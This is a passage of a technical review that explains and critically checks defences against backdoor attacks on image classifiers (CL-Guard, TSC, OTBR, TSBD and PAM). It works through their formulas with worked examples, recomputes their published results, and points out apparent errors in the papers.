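The ranking rule as printed also compares the weights themselves instead of their absolute values, so it would discard large negative weights, which can matter as much as large positive ones. Zhu and Gupta rank by absolute value, and CL-Guard presumably does too.

### The mask schedule

The share of weights in the mask, called the coverage, changes from epoch to epoch. The printed formula for epoch p is

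C_p = C_f + (C_t − C_f) · (1 − (p − p₀)/E)³

where p₀ is the starting epoch and E the number of epochs. At the start, the fraction is 0, the bracket is 1, and the coverage is C_t. At the end, the bracket is 0 and the coverage is C_f. Yet Xiao and colleagues call C_f the initial coverage, and they leave C_t undefined.

The formula comes from Zhu and Gupta, who use it to control the share of weights removed. That share rises quickly at first, while many connections are redundant, and then more slowly. They use the subscript f for the final value, so if CL-Guard follows their notation, the word "initial" is a mistake. Kim and colleagues use the subscript t for the target value and put it where CL-Guard has C_f. If CL-Guard follows them, the wording is right and the formula has its two symbols swapped.

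C_f is the share of weights connected to critical neurons. If 60% of the neurons in every layer are critical, 36% of the weights have a critical neuron at both ends. For example, suppose that C_f is 36%, C_t is 80%, and training lasts 50 epochs.

| Coverage | Start | After 10 epochs | After 25 epochs | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula as printed | 80% | 58.5% | 41.5% | 36% |
| With C_f and C_t swapped | 36% | 57.5% | 74.5% | 80% |

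In the first row, S-Net starts with most of the weights, probably including many that serve the backdoor, and loses them. In the second, it starts small and gains weights that A-Net has been training. Xiao and colleagues write that S-Net starts from the top C_f of the weights and gradually adds good neurons from the remainder, which fits only the second row. The formula's symbols are therefore probably swapped, so it is worth checking the released code before using the method.

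The interval K is 30 steps when the clean set is 10% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, that clean set has 5,000 images, which gives 20 steps per epoch at a batch size of 256. The printed algorithm resets its step counter every epoch, so the mask would change once per epoch.

### The two-part update and the loss

A weight outside the mask has no effect on S-Net's output, so S-Net can't show how to improve it. A-Net can, because it uses every weight. The update combines the two:

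W ← W − η · [ M ⊙ g_S + (1 − M) ⊙ g_A ]

Here η is the learning rate, and g_S and g_A are the gradients of S-Net's and A-Net's losses. Xiao and colleagues write the two gradients with W and W′ but do not define W′. The formula works only if the weights outside the mask get A-Net's gradient, which is also how Kim and colleagues write it.

Suppose η is 0.01. A selected weight of 0.500 with an S-Net gradient of 0.2 becomes 0.498, whatever A-Net's gradient is. An unselected weight of 0.100 with an A-Net gradient of −0.3 becomes 0.103. If the unselected weight keeps growing, it may enter S-Net at a later mask update.

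Kim and colleagues introduced this update because earlier pruning methods trained unselected weights with gradients calculated as if those weights were zero. In one of their tests, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points each time such a method changed its mask, but by only 2 to 5 points with the two-part update. Their networks had no backdoors, so the result supports the claim that CL-Guard recovers accuracy, but not the claim that it removes triggers. Clean images barely activate backdoor neurons, so A-Net's gradients for those neurons' weights may be small, and training may leave the weights mostly unchanged.

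CL-Guard's printed loss is

L = CE_S + CE_A + T² · KL

The first two terms are each network's cross-entropy on the clean labels. The third is the divergence between their predictions at temperature T, as in distillation. The factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients at higher temperatures.

Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, S-Net assigns 0.7 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog", while A-Net assigns 0.9 and 0.1. At T = 1, the cross-entropies are 0.36 for S-Net and 0.11 for A-Net. The divergence is 0.12 if A-Net's prediction is the target. The loss is the sum of these three terms, which is 0.58 when calculated from the unrounded values.

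Xiao and colleagues describe each network's output as a target for the other, which would require two divergence terms, but they print only one. Kim and colleagues use two, one in each network's loss. They also omit the divergence for the first 70 epochs on CIFAR-10, since an untrained teacher could hinder the other network. CL-Guard needs this delay less because both its networks start from a trained model, but A-Net also starts with the suspect model's classifier and all the weights that CL-Guard has not cleaned.

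### Whether cooperation aligns the weights

According to Xiao and colleagues, the collaboration "aligns weight distributions" and so gradually removes what is left of the backdoor. The printed loss contains only a distance between predictions, not between weights.

There is little to align in the feature extractor because both networks use the same stored values for the selected weights, so these weights match before training begins. The networks differ only in the weights that S-Net treats as zero. If coverage grows, this difference shrinks regardless of the loss.

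The two classifiers have separate weights, which could move closer together. The divergence term may encourage this by making the predictions more alike, but it doesn't have to, because very different weights can give the same predictions. For example, adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all the class scores by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change.

Xiao and colleagues report no measurement of alignment, such as the distance between the classifiers or the distribution of the weights before and after training. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues plotted the size of each neuron's weights before and after repair with their own method, and found that the neurons with the largest weights changed most.

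Alignment would not necessarily remove a backdoor either. If A-Net still has the backdoor, making S-Net's weights more like A-Net's could bring it back in S-Net. The low attack success rates suggest that this did not happen in the tests, but they don't show that alignment was the reason.

### The security effectiveness index

Xiao and colleagues combine security and accuracy in one number, the security effectiveness index (SEI):

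SEI = (ΔASR − γ · max(ΔACC, 0)) / ASR_before × 100%

ΔASR is the fall in the ASR, ΔACC is the fall in clean accuracy, and γ is 1. A gain in accuracy adds nothing to the result, and a negative result counts as 0.

In the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, CL-Guard lowered the ASR from 98.23% to 0.43%, a fall of 97.80 points. Accuracy fell from 93.37% to 91.20%, or 2.17 points. The index is therefore

(97.80 − 2.17) / 98.23 = 97.35%

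With γ at 1, losing a point of accuracy counts no more than leaving a point of ASR in place. An owner may give accuracy more weight, since lower accuracy affects every user, while the backdoor matters only when somebody uses the trigger.

The index resembles the defence effectiveness rating (DER) of Zhu and colleagues, (ΔASR − ΔACC + 1)/2, where ΔASR and ΔACC are falls written as fractions, with negative values set to 0. The scales differ, so a defence that changes nothing has an SEI of 0% but a DER of 50%.

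The CIFAR-10 table seems to confuse SEI with DER for the baselines NAD and I-BAU, whose values in the SEI column match the DER formula. Against the label-consistent attack, NAD lowered the ASR only from 92.89% to 84.35%. The table lists its SEI as 53.81%, but the SEI formula gives 8.2%. The error makes both baselines look better than they were, so correcting it improves CL-Guard's results relative to theirs.

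### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

The main tests used a PreAct-ResNet18 network, a 10% poisoning rate and a clean set of 10% of the training data, which is twice the share in the main NAD tests. The five baselines ran with the default settings of the benchmark by Wu and colleagues:

- Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images until accuracy falls too far, and then fine-tunes the rest.
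- ANP, by Wu and Wang, looks for small changes to neurons that raise the loss on clean images, and removes the neurons most sensitive to them.
- NAD trains the model to match the attention maps of a fine-tuned copy.
- I-BAU, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, introduced, searches for a single small pattern that causes errors when added to all the clean images, and trains the model to ignore it.
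- FT-SAM, by Zhu and colleagues, fine-tunes the model while changing its weights in the most harmful direction, with bigger changes for bigger weights.

The table gives averages over 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on Tiny-ImageNet, recalculated from the individual results because of the SEI error and because some printed averages do not match those results.

| | CIFAR-10: accuracy / ASR | Highest ASR | SEI | Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy / ASR | Highest ASR | SEI |
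|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.5% / 97.2% | 100.0% | – | 57.2% / 97.1% | 100.0% | – |
| Fine-pruning | 92.8% / 23.2% | 87.9% | 75.6% | 52.6% / 37.8% | 87.8% | 56.4% |
| ANP | 85.6% / 82.0% | 100.0% | 11.9% | 53.2% / 67.2% | 99.9% | 27.5% |
| NAD | 91.9% / 25.3% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 49.0% / 25.6% | 84.3% | 64.6% |
| I-BAU | 90.5% / 5.8% | 22.8% | 91.8% | 55.0% / 32.0% | 77.3% | 65.2% |
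| FT-SAM | 92.8% / 8.0% | 42.7% | 91.1% | 49.7% / 33.5% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| CL-Guard | 92.5% / 2.6% | 7.7% | 96.7% | 52.5% / 2.1% | 6.7% | 92.9% |

CL-Guard's average ASR was 2.58% on CIFAR-10 and 2.11% on Tiny-ImageNet. It preserved accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet it lost 4.7 points, about a twelfth of the undefended model's accuracy. I-BAU lost only 2.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

In their abstract, Xiao and colleagues report that CL-Guard improves SEI by 21.23% over FT-SAM, which they call the state of the art. However, I-BAU had the best SEI of the baselines on both datasets. CL-Guard led I-BAU by 4.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 27.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, and led FT-SAM by 5.5 and 34.6. NAD had the lowest ASR of the baselines on Tiny-ImageNet, at 25.6%.

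The next table gives the ASR for each attack. SIG is a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern to the image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: I-BAU | FT-SAM | CL-Guard | Tiny-ImageNet: I-BAU | FT-SAM | CL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37% | 1.74% | 0.32% | 77.29% | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| Blended | 0.60% | 18.17% | 0.43% | 11.25% | 85.00% | 0.69% |
| Trojan | 4.08% | 1.19% | 3.76% | 1.67% | 0.56% | 0.20% |
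| SIG | 0.01% | 0.20% | 0.50% | 17.48% | 88.99% | 5.37% |
| Label-consistent | 10.58% | 42.72% | 6.32% | – | – | – |
| Input-aware | 10.03% | 17.82% | 7.67% | 1.97% | 0.30% | 0.29% |
| Invisible, different for each image | 22.84% | 0.74% | 0.74% | – | – | – |
| WaNet | 0.46% | 0.23% | 0.35% | 3.66% | 0.73% | 0.25% |
| BPP | 1.18% | 0.26% | 1.23% | 60.38% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Refool | 11.02% | 3.57% | 2.12% | 39.34% | 35.57% | 5.32% |
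| Low-frequency | 2.21% | 1.89% | 4.97% | 75.26% | 89.85% | 6.65% |

The paper lists 2.97% for CL-Guard against the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10, but only 4.97% is consistent with both the SEI for that attack and the average of 2.58%.

By SEI, CL-Guard came first in only five of the 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and six of the nine on Tiny-ImageNet, although Xiao and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms existing defences across all the attacks. It was less than three points behind the best defence in the others. Its main strength is that it never failed badly, whereas every baseline had an ASR above 20% on at least one attack in each dataset. Xiao and colleagues also report that, with a VGG network, CL-Guard's average ASR was 12.26 points lower than that of the best baseline, at almost the same accuracy.

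The tables give one figure per attack, with no spread over repeated runs. A spread would be useful because CL-Guard chooses about half of its critical set at random.

The SIG result on Tiny-ImageNet is also hard to interpret. Each of the 200 classes has 0.5% of the images, so a clean-label attack on one class cannot reach the stated 10% poisoning rate. Zhu and colleagues left SIG out of their own Tiny-ImageNet tests for this reason.

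### How the baselines did elsewhere

Some of the baselines performed much better in their developers' tests. Wu and Wang used ANP with only 500 clean images from CIFAR-10 and lowered the average ASR over six attacks to 1.2%. In the CL-Guard tests, which used 5,000 images, the average ASR with ANP was 82%. ANP left both accuracy and ASR exactly unchanged for the Trojan attack, so it probably removed no neurons. For BadNets, it cut accuracy to 58% but the ASR only to 86%. Zhu and colleagues, who also used default settings, measured an average ASR of 30% and suggest that ANP needs a different pruning threshold for each attack. The CL-Guard results are therefore weak evidence of how well ANP works when properly tuned.

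The difference for FT-SAM matters more because it affects the main comparison. Both studies test six of the same attacks on Tiny-ImageNet: BadNets, Blended, Trojan, input-aware, WaNet and low-frequency.

| Six shared attacks on Tiny-ImageNet | Clean data | Average ASR | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM, tested by Zhu and colleagues | 5% | 1.1% | 4.3 points |
| FT-SAM, tested by Xiao and colleagues | 10% | 29.4% | 7.0 points |
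| CL-Guard, tested by Xiao and colleagues | 10% | 1.4% | 4.5 points |

When its developers tested it, FT-SAM did about as well as CL-Guard with half the clean data. Different settings may explain why it did worse in Xiao and colleagues' tests. Zhu and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and allowed weight changes four times as large on Tiny-ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, while Xiao and colleagues used default settings and 50 epochs (which they call "iterations"). Zhu and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet tests have no results to compare with FT-SAM's failures against SIG and Refool, so CL-Guard may still have an advantage against those attacks.

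I-BAU is a more reliable comparison on CIFAR-10. Its average ASR was 5.73% in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 5.76% in Xiao and colleagues' tests, although the attacks and the amount of clean data differed. On Tiny-ImageNet, it did poorly in both studies, with ASRs of 60.54% and 32.03%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger images make it harder to find the pattern that I-BAU trains against.

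## Aligning and merging the weights of two models

In CL-Guard, "alignment" has a loose meaning, since the method never matches the neurons of its two networks. Two other repair methods match neurons and then combine the weights of two models. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), which uses a trusted clean set and connects the suspect model to a rearranged copy of itself. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR), which needs no data and blends the suspect model with a copy pruned of its most suspicious neurons.

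### Why the order of the neurons matters

The neurons in a layer have no natural order. Suppose a small network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

a₁ = φ(2x₁), a₂ = φ(3x₂), output = a₁ − a₂

Swapping the two neurons, together with the weights that lead into and out of them, changes the list of weights but not the output.

| | Into neuron 1 | Into neuron 2 | Out of neurons 1 and 2 |
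|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, −1) |
| Swapped | (0, 3) | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Average of the two | (1, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) | (0, 0) |

The first two networks give the same output for every input, but averaging their weights produces a network that always outputs 0. Undoing the swap before averaging would have produced the original network.

The same holds for larger networks. In the notation of *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), if the matrix Pₗ reorders layer l, the new weights and biases are

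W̃ₗ = Pₗ · Wₗ · Pₗ₋₁ᵀ and b̃ₗ = Pₗ · bₗ

The factor Pₗ₋₁ᵀ compensates for the new order of the neurons in the layer below. For a layer of 512 neurons, the number of possible orders has more than 1,000 digits.

A program can match two models by recording each neuron's activity on the same images and looking for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) reordered neurons to connect large, independently trained image networks by a straight line in weight space along which the loss did not rise. Researchers say that two models connected this way lie in the same basin.

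Reordering did not work well for thin networks, which have few neurons per layer. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that the evidence mostly concerns pairs of networks, and that an order that aligns a network with one other network may not align it with a third. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that reordering can always connect the best solutions, but only for a class of networks without the non-linear function φ. Even after matching, averaging can make the merged network's activity vary too little from one input to the next, which *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) calls variance collapse.

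### Curves between two models

The path between two models can also bend. TSC uses a quadratic Bézier curve:

γ(t) = (1 − t)² · θ_A + 2t(1 − t) · θ_M + t² · θ_B

θ_A and θ_B are the complete weights of the two models, and θ_M is a third set of weights that bends the curve between them. The curve runs from θ_A at t = 0 to θ_B at t = 1. At t = 0.4, the weights on the curve are 36% θ_A, 48% θ_M and 16% θ_B. Training starts with θ_M halfway between the two models. Each step picks a random t, computes the loss of the model at that point on clean data, and adjusts only θ_M.

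*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used such curves to repair backdoored models. Its method, mode connectivity repair (MCR), takes two models trained on the same poisoned data and connects them by a curve trained on a small amount of clean data. Models along the curve kept high clean accuracy and had a low ASR.

A defender with only one suspect model can connect it to a slightly fine-tuned copy, but Peng and colleagues show a case in which this fails because the copy stays in the same loss basin. The copy's neurons, including the backdoor neurons, still line up with the original's, so mixing the two models preserves the backdoor.

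### How TSC works

TSC makes a more distant copy by reordering the neurons:

1. It copies the suspect model and reorders each layer so that the activity of the paired neurons on clean images differs as much as possible. The copy still computes exactly the same function, including the backdoor.
2. It trains a curve between the suspect model and the copy on clean images for 200 epochs, and takes the model at t = 0.4.
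3. It reorders this new model so that its neurons match those of the suspect model as closely as possible.
4. It trains a second curve, from the suspect model to the realigned one, and again takes the model at t = 0.4.
5. It fine-tunes the result slightly and uses it as the suspect model for the next round. The default for classifiers is three rounds.

The second step is meant to find a model with a high loss on poisoned images. The defender has no poisoned images on which to measure this loss, so TSC uses a fixed t. Values of t closer to 0.5 remove more of the backdoor but reduce accuracy more.

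The loss on poisoned images rises because the middle of the first curve mixes the weights of unrelated neurons. This damages both performance on the clean task and the backdoor. Training on clean images restores performance on the clean task but does not train the network to respond to the trigger again.

Peng and colleagues support this with a theorem. In the first layer, the features at point t differ from the suspect model's by at most

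t · M + 2t(1 − t) · ‖W̃‖ · ‖x‖

where M is the distance between the features of the two end models for the input x, and W̃ measures how far the curve's weights bend away from the straight line. An exact copy has an M of 0, so reordering can only raise this limit. The proof carries the limit through the remaining layers and arrives at an upper bound on the loss.

The theorem shows only that an upper bound on the loss rises, which allows a higher loss but does not guarantee one, so it does not support the abstract's claim that TSC provably amplifies the loss on poisoned samples. The bound also rises for clean images, so the theorem can't explain why TSC degrades the backdoor more than the clean task. That difference depends on the training with clean images, and the evidence for it is experimental. In a test with an invisible trigger that differs for each image, the loss on poisoned images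 rose sharply along the first curve. The loss on clean images also rose, which is why TSC needs the second curve.

The second curve starts at a model that still has the backdoor, and the point at t = 0.4 takes 36% of its weights directly from that model, so one round was often not enough to remove it. With 10% of the training data poisoned, fewer than three rounds removed some of the backdoors, such as BadNets. With 1% poisoned, stopping every attack took all three rounds.

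Three rounds require a lot of computation. With 2,500 clean images, training six curves for 200 epochs each means processing three million images. Peng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models for 100 epochs, or five million images, so TSC saves less than half the computation of training from scratch. Its main advantage over retraining is that it needs only a small clean set.

### Results for classifiers and encoders

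In the main tests, every defence had a set of clean images 5% the size of the training set. The table gives average clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR), calculated from the individual results. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. SAU is a defence that searches for small distortions that mislead the model and trains it to resist them.

| | CIFAR-10, 5% poisoned, 12 attacks | ImageNet100, 1% poisoned, 11 attacks |
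|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.7% / 94.4% | 81.3% / 86.7% |
| MCR | 92.9% / 82.2% | 84.6% / 84.1% |
| FT-SAM | 92.8% / 23.3% | 83.5% / 46.2% |
| I-BAU | 89.3% / 22.1% | 72.2% / 26.9% |
| SAU | 91.0% / 3.0% | 73.2% / 6.5% |
| TSC | 90.2% / 4.9% | 78.4% / 3.6% |

SAU did slightly better than TSC on CIFAR-10 in both accuracy and ASR, but TSC was more consistent. TSC brought the ASR below 15%, the paper's threshold for success, in every test on CIFAR-10, ImageNet100 and GTSRB. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, SAU left an ASR of 36% for the blended attack and reduced accuracy to 65% in the BadNets test.

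TSC only narrowly succeeded against some attacks. Peng and colleagues describe the blended attack at low poisoning rates as the hardest, with ASRs of about 12.5%, but their full results include an ASR of 14.48% for the Narcissus attack on CIFAR-10. TSC also lowered the accuracy of unpoisoned models by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, 0.9 on GTSRB and 2.9 on ImageNet100.

TSC can also repair models trained without class labels, because it reorders neurons using only their activity and can train the curve with the original model's loss. Peng and colleagues tested this on encoders, networks that turn images into features for later tasks, that had been backdoored by the BadEncoder attack. For encoders trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the ASR on three later tasks fell from about 99% to between 1.7% and 10.3%. MCR left an ASR of 65.6% on one of them. The researchers applied I-BAU and SAU, which need labels,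 to the encoder together with a classifier, and both lowered accuracy far more than TSC did. On one task, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 30.1% with I-BAU and 21.5% with SAU, but only to 71.1% with TSC.

The researchers also repaired CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. TSC lowered the ASR from at least 97% to at most 5.3% on five tasks, while MCR left it above 96%. But when CLIP classified CIFAR-10 images without extra training for that task, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 41.6%, and on traffic signs it fell from 29.9% to 17.2%. Both drops are reported only in the appendix. On a set of everyday photographs, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.1%.

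Peng and colleagues suggest that the clean data explains this pattern. They used about 120,000 captioned photographs, which are more similar to the everyday photographs than to the other two sets. Clean data for repairing a general-purpose model therefore has to cover the tasks the model will be used for, which is hard to ensure when its users can choose new tasks.

### OTBR: finding neurons to prune without data

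OTBR first makes a pruned copy of the suspect model. It generates images of random noise with random labels, and trains a copy for 20 steps to raise the loss on them. It then measures how much each neuron's weights have changed:

NWC = Σ |weight after − weight before|

Lin and colleagues found that the neurons whose weights change most when a network unlearns noise also tend to change most when it unlearns poisoned images. A high neuron weight change (NWC) is therefore a sign of a backdoor neuron. By default, OTBR sets the 5% of neurons with the highest NWC to zero in the original suspect model.

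Pruning removes the backdoor but can severely reduce the model's accuracy. In four tests on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 5%, while clean accuracy fell to between 41% and 85%. Other methods would fine-tune the pruned model on clean images to recover accuracy. OTBR has no clean images, so it blends the pruned model with the suspect one instead.

### Optimal transport between neurons

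Optimal transport is the problem of moving material from a set of sources to a set of destinations at the lowest total cost. Source i has an amount αᵢ, destination j must receive βⱼ, and moving one unit between them costs Cᵢⱼ. The solution is a table of amounts Tᵢⱼ, none of them negative, that minimises

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ = αᵢ and Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ = βⱼ

In OTBR, the sources are the neurons of a layer in the pruned model, and the destinations are the neurons of the same layer in the suspect model. The cost is the squared distance between their weights. Every source has the same amount, but each destination receives an amount proportional to its NWC, so the most suspicious neurons receive the most.

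Suppose a layer has three neurons, each with weights for ears, wings and the square. The ear neuron is (2, 0, 0), the wing neuron is (0, 2, 0) and the backdoor neuron is (0, 0, 4). Pruning sets the backdoor neuron to (0, 0, 0). Each source neuron has two units. The backdoor neuron changed four times as much as either of the others during unlearning, so the destination neurons receive one, one and four units. The plan with the lowest total transport cost is the following, with the cost per unit in brackets.

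| From the pruned model | To the ear neuron | To the wing neuron | To the backdoor neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear neuron | 1 (cost 0) | 0 (cost 8) | 1 (cost 20) |
| Wing neuron | 0 (cost 8) | 1 (cost 0) | 1 (cost 20) |
| Zeroed neuron | 0 (cost 4) | 0 (cost 4) | 2 (cost 16) |

Each destination's new weights are the average of the weights it receives. The ear and wing neurons stay the same. The backdoor neuron's place receives a quarter of the ear neuron's weights, a quarter of the wing neuron's and half of the zeroed neuron's, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0).

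OTBR also adjusts the next layer's incoming weights to fit, and repeats the procedure up to the last layer. It then combines the transported model with the suspect one:

θ = λ · θ_transported + (1 − λ) · θ_suspect

With the default λ of 0.5, the backdoor neuron becomes (0.25, 0.25, 2). It responds half as strongly to the square as before, and it now also responds to ears and wings.

If all three destinations received the same amount, the optimal transport plan would match every neuron to itself. The backdoor neuron's place would then receive only zeros, as in plain averaging of the pruned and suspect models. Lin and colleagues tested plain averaging on CIFAR-10, and the table gives the clean accuracy and ASR.

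| Attack | Pruned model | Plain average | OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.0% / 1.6% | 91.3% / 81.1% | 90.1% / 1.1% |
| Blended | 69.1% / 4.7% | 92.1% / 16.8% | 92.0% / 1.6% |
| Low-frequency | 54.2% / 0.8% | 91.0% / 60.4% | 87.7% / 9.7% |
| Invisible, different for each image | 40.6% / 0.0% | 89.8% / 40.6% | 85.3% / 9.5% |

Plain averaging recovered accuracy but also much of the backdoor. In the example, averaging halves the neuron's response to the square with or without transport, so weakening this response can't fully explain the difference. The clean weights that transport puts in the backdoor neuron's place probably interfere with the backdoor further, and adjusting the later layers adds to the effect. Assigning equal or random amounts to the destinations also gave poor results, so the matching has to favour suspicious neurons.

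### OTBR's results

Lin and colleagues tested the four attacks in the table above plus Trojan, input-aware and WaNet, all with a 10% poisoning rate. They used all seven on CIFAR-10, five on Tiny-ImageNet and four on CIFAR-100, for 16 tests in total. The next table gives average clean accuracy and ASR. CLP, the only other method in that table that needs no data, removes neurons whose output is unusually sensitive to changes in the input. The remaining defences had 5% of the clean data.

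| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.3% / 97.2% | 56.3% / 99.2% | 66.4% / 95.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.2% / 58.7% | 52.3% / 52.9% | 65.5% / 6.8% |
| NAD | 92.1% / 36.2% | 47.0% / 12.1% | 67.9% / 30.3% |
| ANP | 92.1% / 36.5% | 52.2% / 20.3% | 61.8% / 9.9% |
| I-BAU | 88.2% / 19.4% | 52.0% / 85.2% | 63.5% / 39.5% |
| CLP | 90.1% / 75.0% | 56.2% / 80.8% | 55.5% / 90.7% |
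| OTBR | 88.6% / 5.8% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 64.1% / 3.4% |

OTBR succeeded in all 16 tests by the paper's standard, which requires an ASR below 20% and an accuracy drop of less than ten points. ANP came second, with ten successes. OTBR's highest ASR was 10.9%, for WaNet on CIFAR-10, and its largest accuracy drop was 7.6 points. These main tests include no clean-label attacks, so they cover a narrower range than TSC's.

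The OTBR preprint, *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024), reports a total running time of about three seconds on CIFAR-10. It also tests BadNets at lower poisoning rates. At 0.5%, OTBR lowered the ASR from 50.1% to 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.3% to 2.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. At 1% on Tiny-ImageNet, however, accuracy fell by almost nine points. A defender without any labelled images could not notice such a loss.

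### Two meanings of alignment

| | TSC | OTBR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 5% of the training set | None |
| Second model | Reordered copy | Pruned copy |
| Compares neurons by | Activity on clean images | Weights |
| Matching | One to one | One neuron can contribute to several |

TSC first makes the neuron order of the two models differ, to move away from the backdoor. It then aligns the models by undoing that difference, to recover accuracy.

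OTBR does not need to reorder neurons, because the surviving neurons of the pruned copy are still in their original places. It uses alignment to fill the places of the pruned neurons with clean weights. An exact match would leave those places empty.

### When merging can bring the backdoor back

A merge can restore the backdoor if the suspect model contributes too much. Lin and colleagues recommend a λ between 0.4 and 0.8, since lower values leave more of the backdoor and higher ones reduce accuracy. They derived this range from a BadNets test in which they could measure the attack success rate. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the range suits another attack.

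The same risk applies to models repaired by other methods. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, mixed the weights of repaired models with those of the original backdoored ones along a straight line. They tested five repair methods, including ANP, I-BAU and FT-SAM. Once the backdoored model supplied more than half of the mixture, the ASR could rise above 20%. This result suggests that it is dangerous to average a repaired model with the original to improve its accuracy.

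For comparison, Min and colleagues also fine-tuned models on images with the real trigger and correct labels, which a defender normally can't do. With these models, the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. A low attack success rate in the repaired model therefore does not show how much of the backdoored model can be mixed in without reactivating the backdoor.

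Very wide networks may also be a problem for TSC. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), researchers have found that wider networks tend to connect in a straight line even without reordering, and that their merged model behaves more like an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks. An ensemble of two networks with the same backdoor would presumably have it too, so reordering a copy might no longer raise the loss on poisoned images.

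Min and colleagues use mixed models to make the repair itself more robust. Their method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), takes a step from the current weights W towards the backdoored weights W₀:

W′ = W + ρ · (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

PAM computes the gradient at W′, where the backdoor is stronger, but uses it to update W. The training data consists of clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. Repeating this update moves the model further from the backdoored one than ordinary fine-tuning does. Across four attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, PAM lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.1% to 2.2%, while accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. Mixing the repaired model with the original then restored much less of the backdoor than it did for models repaired with the five other methods.

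## Checking for surviving backdoor neurons

A repaired model can have an attack success rate (ASR) close to zero and still contain neurons that respond to the trigger. The repair may only have weakened the links between these neurons and the target class, and later training can strengthen those links again. Backdoor neurons may survive because the clean task also uses them, because the repair protects too many neurons, or because fine-tuning partly restores their weights. They are also hard to remove if the backdoor follows a direction inside the network that the clean task needs.

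### Finding the neurons

Researchers usually identify backdoor neurons by their trigger-activated change (TAC), the average difference that the trigger makes to a neuron's activity:

TAC = average of [a(x with trigger) − a(x)]

A neuron with an average activity of 0.2 on ordinary images and 1.9 on the same images with the square has a TAC of 1.7. Defenders can't calculate TAC because they don't have the trigger, so repair methods such as fine-pruning and ANP have to estimate from clean images which neurons belong to the backdoor. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki et al., 2025) reports that these estimates often agree poorly with TAC.

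*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses unlearning instead. Its method, Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD), trains a copy of the suspect model to raise its loss on clean images until its accuracy is very low, for example 10%. It then measures how much each neuron's weights have changed, as OTBR later did after unlearning random noise. The paper compares this clean unlearning with poison unlearning, which raises the loss on triggered images and so requires the trigger. In four backdoored models of one network type, the neurons in the last convolutional layer that changed most in one process also tended to change most in the other.

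Lin and colleagues use neuron activity to explain why unlearning clean images, such as those of cats, exposes the neurons that detect the square. In their example, the highest average activity of any neuron was 1.71 in a backdoored network and 0.57 in a clean one, and the high values came from triggered images. Poison unlearning lowered this activity, while clean unlearning raised it further and drowned out the signals the network uses for clean images. Both processes therefore changed mostly the same neurons, in opposite directions.

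Ranking neurons by weight change placed more of the highest-TAC neurons at the top than four other rankings did, including those of fine-pruning and ANP.

### Neurons that serve both tasks

The tests of TSBD also suggest that the clean task uses many of the backdoor neurons. Lin and colleagues set weights to zero, starting with the neurons that had changed most, until the ASR was practically zero. Over four attacks on CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 92.7% to 74.2% when they zeroed every weight of the selected neurons, but only to 82.3% when they zeroed just the weights that had changed most. The remaining weights in these suspicious-looking neurons were evidently useful for clean images.

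Neurons of this kind can enter CL-Guard's critical set if they also help to recognise clean images of the target class. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but write that backdoor neurons rarely rank high on clean inputs, whatever the poisoning rate. They conclude that the critical set contains very few of them. They do not report a count, although they planted the backdoors themselves and could have measured the TAC of every neuron in the set.

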